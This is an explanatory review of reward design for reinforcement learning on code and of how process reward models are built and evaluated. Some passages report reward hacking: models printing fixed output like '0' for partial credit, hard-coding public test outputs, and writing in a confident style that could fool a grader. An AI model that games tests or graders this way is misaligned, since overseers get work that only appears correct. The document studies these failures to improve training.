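Even without unlucky groups, the two rewards can favour different programs. The average pass-rate reward is the chance of passing each test, averaged over the tests, while the average binary reward is the chance that a single program passes them all. A model that always solves the problem maximises both, so the difference matters only while the model still fails. Suppose that brute force always passes 8 of 10 tests, while an attempt at the fast algorithm passes all 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise passes 3. The fast algorithm then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, which is less than the 0.80 for brute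 force. It has to succeed more than 71% of the time before the pass-rate reward favours it. Counting tests therefore makes the model too cautious here, the opposite of the Go example, where counting points made the program too bold.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes a reward based instead on the largest inputs a program can handle. A program earns 1/6 for passing every test with inputs up to length 100, 2/6 for lengths up to 1,000, and so on up to 1 for passing every test. A slow program therefore gets little credit, however many small tests the problem has. In experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, this reward moved the model along the existing trade-off curve between correctness and efficiency but not beyond it. A continuous version did slightly worse.

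### A controlled comparison

The most direct comparison of the two rewards is *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Nanjing University. The team trained three small open models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench (recent contest problems) and LeetCodeDataset (problems from a practice site), changing only the reward between runs. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem, or about 14 passes through the data. The researchers used each batch of programs for a single update, so clipping had no effect. They then tested the models on 403 other problems.

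| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On pass@1, the chance that a single program succeeds, the two rewards score almost the same in three of the four comparisons, and the binary reward scores 2.2 points higher in the fourth. On pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 programs succeeds, the binary reward has a small lead in all four, of about 2 points. In the first comparison, 15 test problems were solved only with the binary reward and 8 only with the pass-rate reward, and 23 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. The agreement across all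 four comparisons is stronger evidence, though they share the same test problems and the table doesn't report variation across repeated runs. The results are good evidence that the pass-rate reward brought no lasting gain, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

In the first comparison, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but its lead then faded. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues suggest that this division amplifies partial credit when few programs pass every test. For example, if three programs pass 5 of 10 tests and a fourth passes 6, GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73. It would get the same advantage if it had passed all 10 tests and the other three had passed none. Under RLOO, its advantage would be +0.1 in the first case and +1.0 in the second.

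Two refinements made no difference either. One gave more weight to harder tests, with difficulty measured by how often programs from three models, including the starting model, had passed each test. It reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The other used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512, reaching 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as using the binary reward throughout. The early lead evidently didn't help the model later in training.

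### Where the extra signal goes

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that programs tend to pass or fail all the tests together, which would make the pass rate nearly binary. Among the groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three distinct pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in them had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1.

They then examined the direction of the updates. They collected 392 problems from an early stage of a pass-rate run, choosing ones where none of the model's 16 programs was fully correct but a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could provide a correct solution. For each problem, they made one small update from the 16 programs and measured the change in the log-probability that the model gives the correct solution, which was close to zero. When they added a rewritten copy of the correct solution to the 16 programs, the update clearly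 raised the probability with either reward.

The researchers examined updates from single programs in 20 groups. In many of these groups, some programs raised the correct solution's probability while others lowered it, and the effects largely cancelled, which is why the group's total was so small. In one group, the problem was to find, for each entry of a grid, the product of all the other entries modulo 12,345. One program worked with enormous whole numbers and passed 84% of the tests before it began to time out. Another was closer to the right method but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests, so it got a smaller advantage.

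To find out how common such cases are, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a failed program as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or relied on tricks that fit the tests, and as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and probably needed only a small repair. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), as in the example of the four programs, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

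The figure depends a good deal on the judge. With other wordings of the instructions, the share of groups showing the conflict ranged from 21.7% to 41.9% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and from 21.5% to 26.6% with GPT-5.4. A group also counts if it has just one conflicting pair among its 16 programs. If the pass rate were unrelated to how close a program was to being correct, nearly every group with several programs of each kind would contain such a pair. In the original analysis, 71% of the 318 groups with both kinds did. In 63.5% of those 318 groups, the best helpful program passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one. The pass rate therefore still seems to track progress, though weakly.

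The measurements with single updates track one reference solution from another model, so they would miss progress towards a different correct program. They also can't explain the small losses on pass@16, because the model would have learned nothing from a binary reward in these groups.

### Many easy tests and a few hard ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, agree that the plain pass rate is a poor reward, but they think partial credit can work with better weights. Their method, VeRPO, starts from a general score. If pᵢⱼ is 1 when program i passes test j and 0 when it fails, and wⱼ is the weight of that test, the reward is

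rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ pᵢⱼ

Let ρⱼ be the share of the group's programs that pass test j. The group's mean reward is then Σⱼ wⱼ ρⱼ. A typical problem has so many easy tests, with ρⱼ near 1, that they supply most of this mean. The researchers call this cardinality bias. They argue that it leads a program to beat the mean mainly by passing more easy tests than the others, while progress on hard tests has little effect. They measured the imbalance for Qwen3-8B before training, counting a test as easy if over 80% of the model's programs passed it. More than 90% of the tests were easy on 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of contest problems. In two other collections, the share of such problems was 57% and 58%.

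Subtracting the mean from the reward shows more exactly where the numbers matter:

Aᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ (pᵢⱼ − ρⱼ)

A test that every program passes contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so adding a thousand such tests would not change the direction of the update. The number of tests of each kind matters when tests fail together. If 90 of 100 tests check ordinary inputs and 10 check a difficult case, a program that handles the difficult case gains at most 0.1, but one mistake that affects ordinary inputs can lower its reward by up to 0.9.

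VeRPO therefore divides each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty:

wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / (N(ρⱼ) + δ)

Here N(ρⱼ) is a smoothed count of the tests whose pass rates are close to ρⱼ, α is 2, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential gives harder tests more weight, and dividing by the count stops a large group of tests with similar pass rates from dominating.

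In an example from Wang and colleagues, 95% of programs pass each of 100 easy tests, and 20% pass each of 10 hard ones. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Plain pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Exponential weights only | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Exponential weights divided by the count | 0.14 | 0.41 |

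Weighting by difficulty alone still ranks A first, because its 100 small weights add up to more than B's 10 larger ones. Also dividing by the count ranks B first. It is less clear that B deserves this, since it fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes. Using this formula means assuming that passing a rare test is stronger evidence of progress than failing common tests is of trouble.

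Reweighting also doesn't resolve the conflict among the four programs, because it corrects for the number of tests but doesn't distinguish a small mistake from a bad method. Suppose the nearly correct program passes two small tests and one of the two large ones, and the wrong idea passes five small tests, including the two that the nearly correct program passes. With the weights above and the smoothing from the paper's examples, the advantages are about +0.48 for brute force, −0.11 for the nearly correct program, +0.07 for the wrong idea and −0.44 for the crash. Before reweighting, they were +0.4, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.4.

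### What the ablations of VeRPO show

The full VeRPO method adds a binary term for full success. For each program, it computes one advantage from the weighted tests and another from full success, then adds them with equal weight. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 TACO problems, with ten rollouts per problem. The model had a single attempt in one setting and up to four in the other, where it saw the test results after each attempt and the reward for full success shrank by 5% with each attempt it used.

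VeRPO beat GRPO with a binary reward in both settings, raising average pass@1 over six benchmarks by 1.26 points with single attempts and 3.12 points with repeated attempts. The largest gain was 8.83 points, on problems from the contest site Codeforces with repeated attempts. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the average gain was 3.53 points. Computing the weights took less than 0.02% of the training time.

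The ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced one part at a time, show where the gains come from. These are pass@1 scores with repeated attempts:

| Reward | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with binary reward | 60.91 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Plain pass rate only | 59.45 | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| VeRPO's test weights only | 62.12 | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| VeRPO's binary term only | 61.58 | 30.64 | 34.68 |
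| Binary term plus plain pass rate | 61.23 | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| Binary term plus difficulty weights, without the count | 60.00 | 30.57 | 35.11 |
| Full VeRPO | 62.52 | 33.07 | 40.44 |

Some of VeRPO's improvement does not come from partial credit. With the binary term alone, VeRPO scores 3 points more than GRPO on Codeforces, presumably because of the different scaling and the discount for extra attempts. Adding the plain pass rate to that term raises the Codeforces score by only 1 more point and slightly lowers the BigCodeBench score, while VeRPO's own weights add nearly 6 points on Codeforces. That larger gain therefore depends on dividing by the count of similar tests, since difficulty weights without this division are no better than the plain pass rate.

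### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies' results for the plain pass rate are broadly consistent. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, the pass rate alone scored below the binary reward on three of the five benchmarks and slightly above it on the other two. The studies differ on whether a refined version can do better.

The refinements differed. Li and colleagues weighted tests by difficulty without correcting for how many tests there were of each kind. Wang and colleagues had tried a similar version, which also disappointed them. Li and colleagues kept their difficulty labels fixed during training, whereas VeRPO recalculates the weights from each new group, so a test loses weight as the model learns to pass it. Li and colleagues also used the two rewards one after the other, in a two-stage run, and never added them together.

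Repeated attempts may matter even more. If a model can see which tests failed and try again, a partly correct program is a useful step towards a full solution, rather than the failure it would be with a single attempt. This fits the results, in which the gains were more than twice as large with repeated attempts. But for its own training with repeated attempts, *COBALT* (2026) replaced the continuous pass rate with a staged reward, after preliminary runs in which models learned to keep producing partly correct programs. It also added a bonus of 0.1 times any improvement over the best earlier attempt, which rewards repairs directly.

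Another difference is that Wang and colleagues reported only pass@1, so their results would not show a loss of variety like the one seen on pass@16 in the Nanjing experiments. The clearest test would be to train with VeRPO's weights on single attempts, for as long as Li and colleagues did, and report both measures. VeRPO's gain with single attempts is small, and its larger gain comes from a setting that the other study didn't test.

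### Credit for code that merely runs

Programs can also earn credit before they pass any test. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, trained small models to write in less common programming languages, where much of the code crashes at first. In one experiment they gave Qwen3-4B a reward of 0.2 for a Lua program that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer, and 1 for a program that passed every test. The model often exploited this by announcing a "draft" and writing a program that printed only fixed text, such as "0", whatever the problem.

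Printing "0" can earn more than a serious attempt. It earns 0.2 every time, while a serious attempt that succeeds with probability p and crashes with probability c earns p + 0.2(1 − p − c) on average, which is more than 0.2 only if p is greater than c/4. A model that crashes in 40% of its attempts must therefore solve more than 10% of the problems for serious attempts to earn more. It is least likely to do so on hard problems in an unfamiliar language, which is where partial credit was supposed to help.

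On held-out Codeforces problems, two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the model with a binary reward. On a version of LiveCodeBench, they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. This second gap may be partly chance, because two other binary runs with the same group size and temperature reached only 19.9% and 21.6%. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which appear in the problem statement. Models then learned to write the expected outputs of those tests into the code.

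Training with the binary reward worked even when the model initially solved as few as 0.09% of the problems in a language. At that rate, one pass through the 5,369 training problems with 32 attempts each would produce about 155 successes in 172,000 programs. For Fortran and OCaml, the reward stayed at zero for the first several updates and then began to rise.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, went much further in the other direction. Their functional score rises in stages:

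| What the program does | Score |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Is valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 · k/T |

About a quarter of the failures in their benchmark were programs that printed nothing, sometimes because the model had computed a result but left out the print statement. They used this scale because a binary reward would score such a program the same as a syntax error. But the scale also gives 0.6 to the program that prints "0", three times what it earned in the Lua experiment.

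The results can't show whether that was a problem, or whether the stages helped. The researchers trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested each version on 20 problems. The share of valid programs rose from 45% before reinforcement learning to 60% in the best version, but that version passed at least one test on only one problem. Two other versions trained with reinforcement learning produced fewer valid programs than the starting model. The reported average rewards also don't match the reward formula, which was 0.6 times the functional score plus 0.4 times a security score. Every program had a perfect security score, so with 45% of programs valid, the average should have been at least 0.45, but the paper gives 0.40. Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot and leave the comparison with a binary reward to future work.

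### What larger projects chose

The French company Mistral tested the pass rate as a reward while developing its first reasoning model (*Magistral*, 2025). Its trainer discards groups whose rewards are all equal, which removed many programming groups. In a test with a 24-billion-parameter model over 250 updates, the pass-rate reward cut the discarded data to a third, but the model ended 2% lower on LiveCodeBench and its solutions grew in length more slowly. Mistral kept the all-or-nothing rule, which requires a program to pass all of 20 randomly chosen tests. As a possible explanation, it suggests that partial rewards may encourage incorrect solutions and react to minor differences between programs. This was one short experiment, but it fits the pattern of partial credit adding training signal without improving the model.

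DeepCoder (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model from the Agentica project and Together AI, was also trained without partial credit. Its score on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% to 60.6%, as Luo, Tan and colleagues report. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that the strict rule was meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only simple cases. For problems with many tests, the reward uses the 15 hardest, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. Leaving out most of the easy tests also keeps them from outweighing the hard ones, though they can't do that under an all-or-nothing rule anyway. DeepCoder's success shows that the strict reward can work well, but not whether it works better than partial credit, because there was no matching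 run to compare.

Xiaomi chose partial credit for its 7-billion-parameter model. *MiMo* (2025) borrows the idea from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a school programming contest that divides each problem into subtasks and awards points for each. Xiaomi's researchers sorted the tests into difficulty levels by how often several models passed them. Under their strict scheme, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier ones. The soft scheme divides each level's points equally among its tests, and a program earns the share of every test it passes. This resembles VeRPO's correction, since adding easy tests makes each of them worth less. The report compares both schemes with a binary reward only in a graph, without numbers in the text. Li and colleagues based their difficulty weights on this design but couldn't reproduce it exactly because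 Xiaomi had not published the details.

The strongest case for partial credit comes from problems that the model never solves. DELTA, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues introduced in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), contains families of artificial programming problems on which the starting model fails even after many attempts. With a binary reward, every group of attempts at these problems scores zero and provides no training signal. The researchers began with a dense reward and, as Li and colleagues describe it, later switched to a binary one. After a long period of almost no reward, accuracy jumped to nearly perfect. They combined this warm-up with other measures, such as replaying earlier successes and ordering the problems by difficulty, so the gain can't be attributed to the dense reward alone. Still, a warm-up can help more when the model has almost no chance of a first success, and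 the two-stage run that brought no gain in the Nanjing study started from a model that could already solve many of its problems.

Another argument for the pass rate is that it tolerates faulty tests. If 1% of tests have a wrong expected output, a problem with 100 tests has only a 37% chance of being free of errors. On a problem with a faulty test, a correct program gets a binary reward of 0 but a pass-rate reward of about 0.99. DeepCoder and MiMo removed problems whose official solution fails any test, and Mistral replaced the expected output of suspicious tests with the most common output of the available solutions. Cleaning the tests in these ways reduces the need for a reward that tolerates errors in them.

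### Scores from a grader

Many tasks have no tests. A mathematical proof needs a reader to judge whether each step follows, unless it is written in a formal language that a program can verify. A second language model can do this and give a score between 0 and 1. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses such fractional scores for proofs. For other kinds of writing, a trainer can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have the grader decide which ones an answer meets.

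A rubric score is the same weighted sum as a score from tests, with criteria in place of tests, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a rubric for a proof gives eight of its ten points for defining terms, treating simple cases and stating the conclusion, and two for the central argument. A proof that meets every criterion except the central argument earns 0.8, like the brute-force program. Giving half marks for incomplete proofs can also encourage caution. If a sketch reliably earns 0.5, while a full attempt earns 1 when it works and 0 when it contains a serious error, the sketch has the higher expected score whenever the full attempt works less than half the time.

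The grader can also be wrong, which adds a problem that exact tests don't have. A test shows for certain whether a program gave the expected output, even if it's unclear how much that is worth. Suppose a grader simply accepts or rejects proofs, accepting 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. If the model's proofs are correct with probability p, the average reward is

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

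If the errors are random, they do limited damage. The reward still rises with p, but 30% less steeply, so training needs more rollouts but goes in the right direction. This holds even when most accepted proofs are wrong, as at p = 0.1, where two-thirds of them are.

Errors that depend on how a proof is written are much worse, because the model can learn to cause them. Suppose the model can write in a confident style that glosses over gaps, and the grader accepts half of the wrong proofs written this way. Even if the style halves the model's real success rate from 10% to 5%, the average reward rises from 0.27 to 0.52. Proofs written without this style would have to be correct 46% of the time to receive the same average reward.

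Wang and colleagues may have seen this happen with code. For comparison with VeRPO, they trained a model on scores from AceCodeRM-7B, a model that had learned to rate programs. With single attempts, the trained model scored on average 0.9 points lower than one trained on a binary reward. With repeated attempts, training collapsed after about 190 updates, and the share of tests that the model's programs passed fell sharply. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to programs unlike those the grader had learned from, but one failed run with one grader can't establish the cause. They could see the collapse because these problems also had tests. For proofs and essays, a trainer would need people or a more reliable grader to re-mark a sample of the answers, because the reward can keep rising while the work gets worse.

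## How process reward models are built and what they measure

A grader of proofs or essays usually gives one score for the whole answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores a solution step by step. For a problem p and a solution with steps s₁ to sₙ, it computes the score of step i from the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself:

rᵢ = R(p, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. An outcome reward model takes the same text as input but gives a single score that estimates the chance that the final answer is correct.

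A process reward model is normally a language model retrained to score the steps of a solution. Some researchers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a number. Others keep that layer, train the model to predict a token for "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and use the probability of "correct" as the score. Because a language model computes its output at each position from the text up to that point, one pass over a finished solution scores every step.

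Text has no built-in unit like a move in Go, so researchers have to choose how to divide a solution into steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their solution-writing model to start each step on a new line. Other researchers cut the text at blank lines. Neither rule guarantees that a step contains exactly one inference, since a blank line can follow ten lines of algebra or the single word "So". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists other methods, such as merging neighbouring steps, cutting according to the model's confidence, and giving every token its own value. A low score on a long step doesn't locate the error very precisely, but dividing the text into short steps leaves many with nothing to judge.

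Getting training labels is the more expensive problem, because a program can check a final answer but not a sentence in the middle of a derivation.

### Labels from people

The obvious way to label the steps of a solution is to have people do it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers then labelled that step and all later ones incorrect, and the earlier steps correct. They discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

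Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 of them, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Annotators labelled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. Before starting, each annotator had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. That threshold is not very high, which suggests that labelling a step leaves a lot of room for judgement.

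Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly under the current PRM, to get the most from each label. In a smaller simulation, this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. For nearly all of PRM800K, annotators stopped at the first negative step. This kept the work manageable, but the dataset contains almost no information about the steps after a mistake.

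### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically instead of using human annotators. A language model, called the completer, receives the solution up to a given step and finishes it N times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does and 0 otherwise.

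With N = 8 continuations per step, this method labeled about 440,000 solutions without human annotation. A ten-step solution needs about 80 continuations, which takes a lot of computation, but Wang and colleagues judged it much cheaper than paying human annotators.

They also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand as a check. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. More continuations made the hard labels worse. If the completer has a chance v of reaching the right answer from a given step, then

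P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − v)ᴺ

If a step is wrong but the completer still reaches the correct answer from it 10% of the time, the step counts as correct with probability 34% at N = 4 continuations and 57% at N = 8. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a step is sound but the completer solves the rest only 2% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability 85%, and the step counts as wrong.

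### A valid step and a promising step

These errors arise because the continuations measure something other than correctness. A PRM can learn to predict whether a step is valid, meaning that it is true and follows from what came before. It can also learn to predict how likely the solution is to end in the right answer from that point on. The two often agree, but they come apart when a solver makes a mistake and then corrects it. Here is a solution to 48 × 35, with invented success chances for a solver that often checks its arithmetic:

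| Step | Valid? | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 48 × 35 = 50 × 35 − 2 × 35 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 50 × 35 = 1,650 | No | 0.70 |
| Check: 100 × 35 = 3,500, and half of that is 1,750, so 1,650 was wrong | Yes | 0.97 |
| 1,750 − 70 = 1,680 | Yes | 1.00 |

The false multiplication scores zero for validity but 0.70 for chance of success. With eight continuations, at least one would almost certainly succeed, so the step would get a hard label of "correct".

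The chance of success also depends on the solver. If the solver never checks its work, the chance might fall to 0.05 after the false multiplication, though the line is equally wrong for every solver. The soft labels therefore estimate the value function of the model that wrote the continuations, much as AlphaGo's second network learned a value function. If that model is stronger or weaker than the policy being trained, the labels don't give the policy's own chance of success.

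Human labels don't always avoid this mixture either. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake as a step with incorrect information, or one after which the solver could not reach the right answer "without undoing that step". The second condition concerns the rest of the solution, but it still counts a step as a mistake if the solver would have to undo it, so the false multiplication is a mistake however likely the solver is to correct it.

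### Labels from another model, and a comparison of all three

The remaining source of step labels is a strong language model that reads the solution and judges each step. This takes much less computation than sampling continuations from every step, but the labels contain whatever errors the judge makes. *PRO-Step* (2026) checks such labels for a system that answers questions by searching documents. Its hand labels for 50 solutions matched the judge's on 84% of the steps. A separate audit with a frontier model measured agreement using kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audited steps, so the last figure is rough.

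Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team compared all three sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, training 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each kind of label and testing them in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM picks one of eight finished solutions, and the score is the share of picks with the right final answer, averaged over seven benchmarks. The other test, ProcessBench, has 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error, if there is one. The PRM must find that step or accept the solution as sound. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and on sound solutions, so a PRM can't score well by accepting or rejecting everything.

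| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judgements by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was best at finding errors, with the least data. Its labels came only from MATH problems, yet it also did best on the harder competition problems in ProcessBench. ProcessBench somewhat favours human labels because its own annotators also looked for the first error. PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, also contains solutions by a different model, so its lead isn't entirely due to the labels. The judge and the continuations can be compared more directly because both labelled the same 860,000 solutions, and the model trained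 on the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher.

On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's continuations accepted only 54% of the flawless solutions, compared with 95% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This would be expected if the sampled labels marked sound steps in hard problems as wrong because the completer couldn't finish the solution. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite problem, accepting 95% of the flawless solutions but locating only 4% of the errors.

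Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining methods. They kept a solution only if the judge's labels and the labels from continuations placed the first error at the same point, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset performed as well as the one trained on all of the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels worked substantially better than soft ones. The final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5.

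More recent projects get their training signal from other sources. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes labels from Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify each step of a proof, and uses them to train a model that reads only ordinary mathematical prose. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distils a language model's own ability to evaluate solutions into a PRM, without using step labels or known answers.

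### Choosing among finished solutions

PRMs first succeeded at choosing among a model's solutions. The model writes many solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them all, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. The model that writes the solutions doesn't change.

To compare whole solutions, the trainer has to combine the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, their product estimates the probability that every step is correct. The product penalises long solutions, so twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, while five steps at 0.95 give 0.77. Using the lowest step score instead ranks the longer solution higher, at 0.98 against 0.95. Neither rule suits scores that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, because each estimate already takes the earlier steps into account. In the multiplication example, the solver reaches the right answer, but the product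 of the four estimates is only 0.61, while the last estimate is 1.00. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, and the product or minimum worked best for those trained on human or model judgements.

In the earliest comparison, step labels added little. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions per GSM8K problem. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, was wrong on 22.3% of the problems. Weighting the votes with an outcome reward model lowered this to 14.8%, and with a PRM to 14.1%. The outcome model's scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to the dataset. In such short problems, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model can learn a good deal about steps from answers alone.

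Lightman and colleagues found a much larger advantage on MATH. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM, a retrained GPT-4, picked one with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both the outcome model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

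The large PRM and the outcome model were trained on different solutions, so part of this gap may have come from the data. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of human annotators to supply the labels. Models trained on step labels outperformed those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. They attribute this to credit assignment, since most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, and a label that locates the mistake is much more informative than one that only marks the solution as wrong.

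Math-Shepherd, which was trained without human labels, scored 44.5% on the same 500 problems when choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model. An outcome model scored 40.4% and voting scored 39.4%. But after reinforcement learning had improved a smaller model, Math-Shepherd's choices on MATH were worse than voting, at 41.1% against 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the PRM was no longer good enough for the improved model.

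By January 2025, better solvers had left this kind of selection less room to improve results. Voting over eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was right on 87.1% of MATH problems. Averaged over the seven benchmarks of the best-of-8 test, voting scored 66.2, higher than any of the four PRMs in the Qwen comparison did, but the PRM trained on filtered labels scored 67.6. The 72-billion-parameter version of that PRM scored 69.3 and an outcome model of the same size scored 68.9, so step scores had almost no advantage over a single score for the whole solution.

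Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, looked for the causes of such disappointing results. Choosing solutions by a reward model did worse than voting on easy problems, where most solutions are right, and better on hard ones. They also found that the highest-scoring wrong solutions usually had answers that were rare in the sample. If 1% of wrong solutions get a very high score by mistake, the chance of at least one such error is 8% among eight wrong solutions and 92% among 256. Voting avoids this problem because a rare answer gets few votes. Li and colleagues' remedy adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, so that frequency also counts, and changes how the model generates solutions. With a PRM, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH to 76%, compared with 61% for picking the top-scoring solution and 64% for voting.

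Selection is also an imperfect test of a PRM. Some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and a PRM loses points for correctly rejecting them. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on such solutions from ProcessBench. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 3.8% of them, the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and the Qwen team's final 7-billion-parameter model in 53.9%. Four publicly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were functioning largely as outcome models.

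### What the scores respond to

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, asked which parts of a step a reward model uses. They split each step into a thought, which describes in words what to do next, and the calculation that carries it out. They used an AlphaZero-style tree search to estimate how often each partial solution led to the right answer. They then trained reward models to prefer the partial solution with the higher estimate, using only pairs whose estimates clearly differed. The models therefore learned to judge how likely a partial solution was to succeed rather than whether its steps were valid.

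The four versions differed in what they could read. To test them, Ma and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct propose five candidates for each step and kept the one with the highest score. These are the accuracies with reward models built on DeepSeek-Math-7B:

| What the reward model reads | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5 | 31.2 |
| All thoughts and calculations | 86.2 | 38.6 |
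| Calculations only | 85.8 | 39.6 |
| Latest calculation only | 82.1 | 37.5 |
| Everything so far and the next thought, without its calculation | 79.4 | 31.0 |

Removing the words made no significant difference. Reading the earlier calculations helped, so the model did more than check the latest line of arithmetic. But on MATH, the latest calculation alone gave about three-quarters of the full improvement.

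Scoring a plan before seeing the calculation hardly worked. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models have difficulty judging the logic of ordinary language. A simpler possibility is that a sensible plan can still lead to a botched calculation, and the thought alone isn't enough to predict whether it will. But with reward models built on Qwen2-7B, scoring the next thought raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.3 points, slightly more than scoring the latest calculation.

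The search also tended to favour short solutions, although the labels were not based on length. Ma and colleagues suspect that their tree search was not thorough enough, but didn't confirm this. Part of the tendency may come from the labels, because a candidate that brings the answer closer leaves fewer chances for a later mistake. This preference is harmless in grade-school arithmetic, but in a long solution it could count against checking, which adds steps without getting nearer to the answer.

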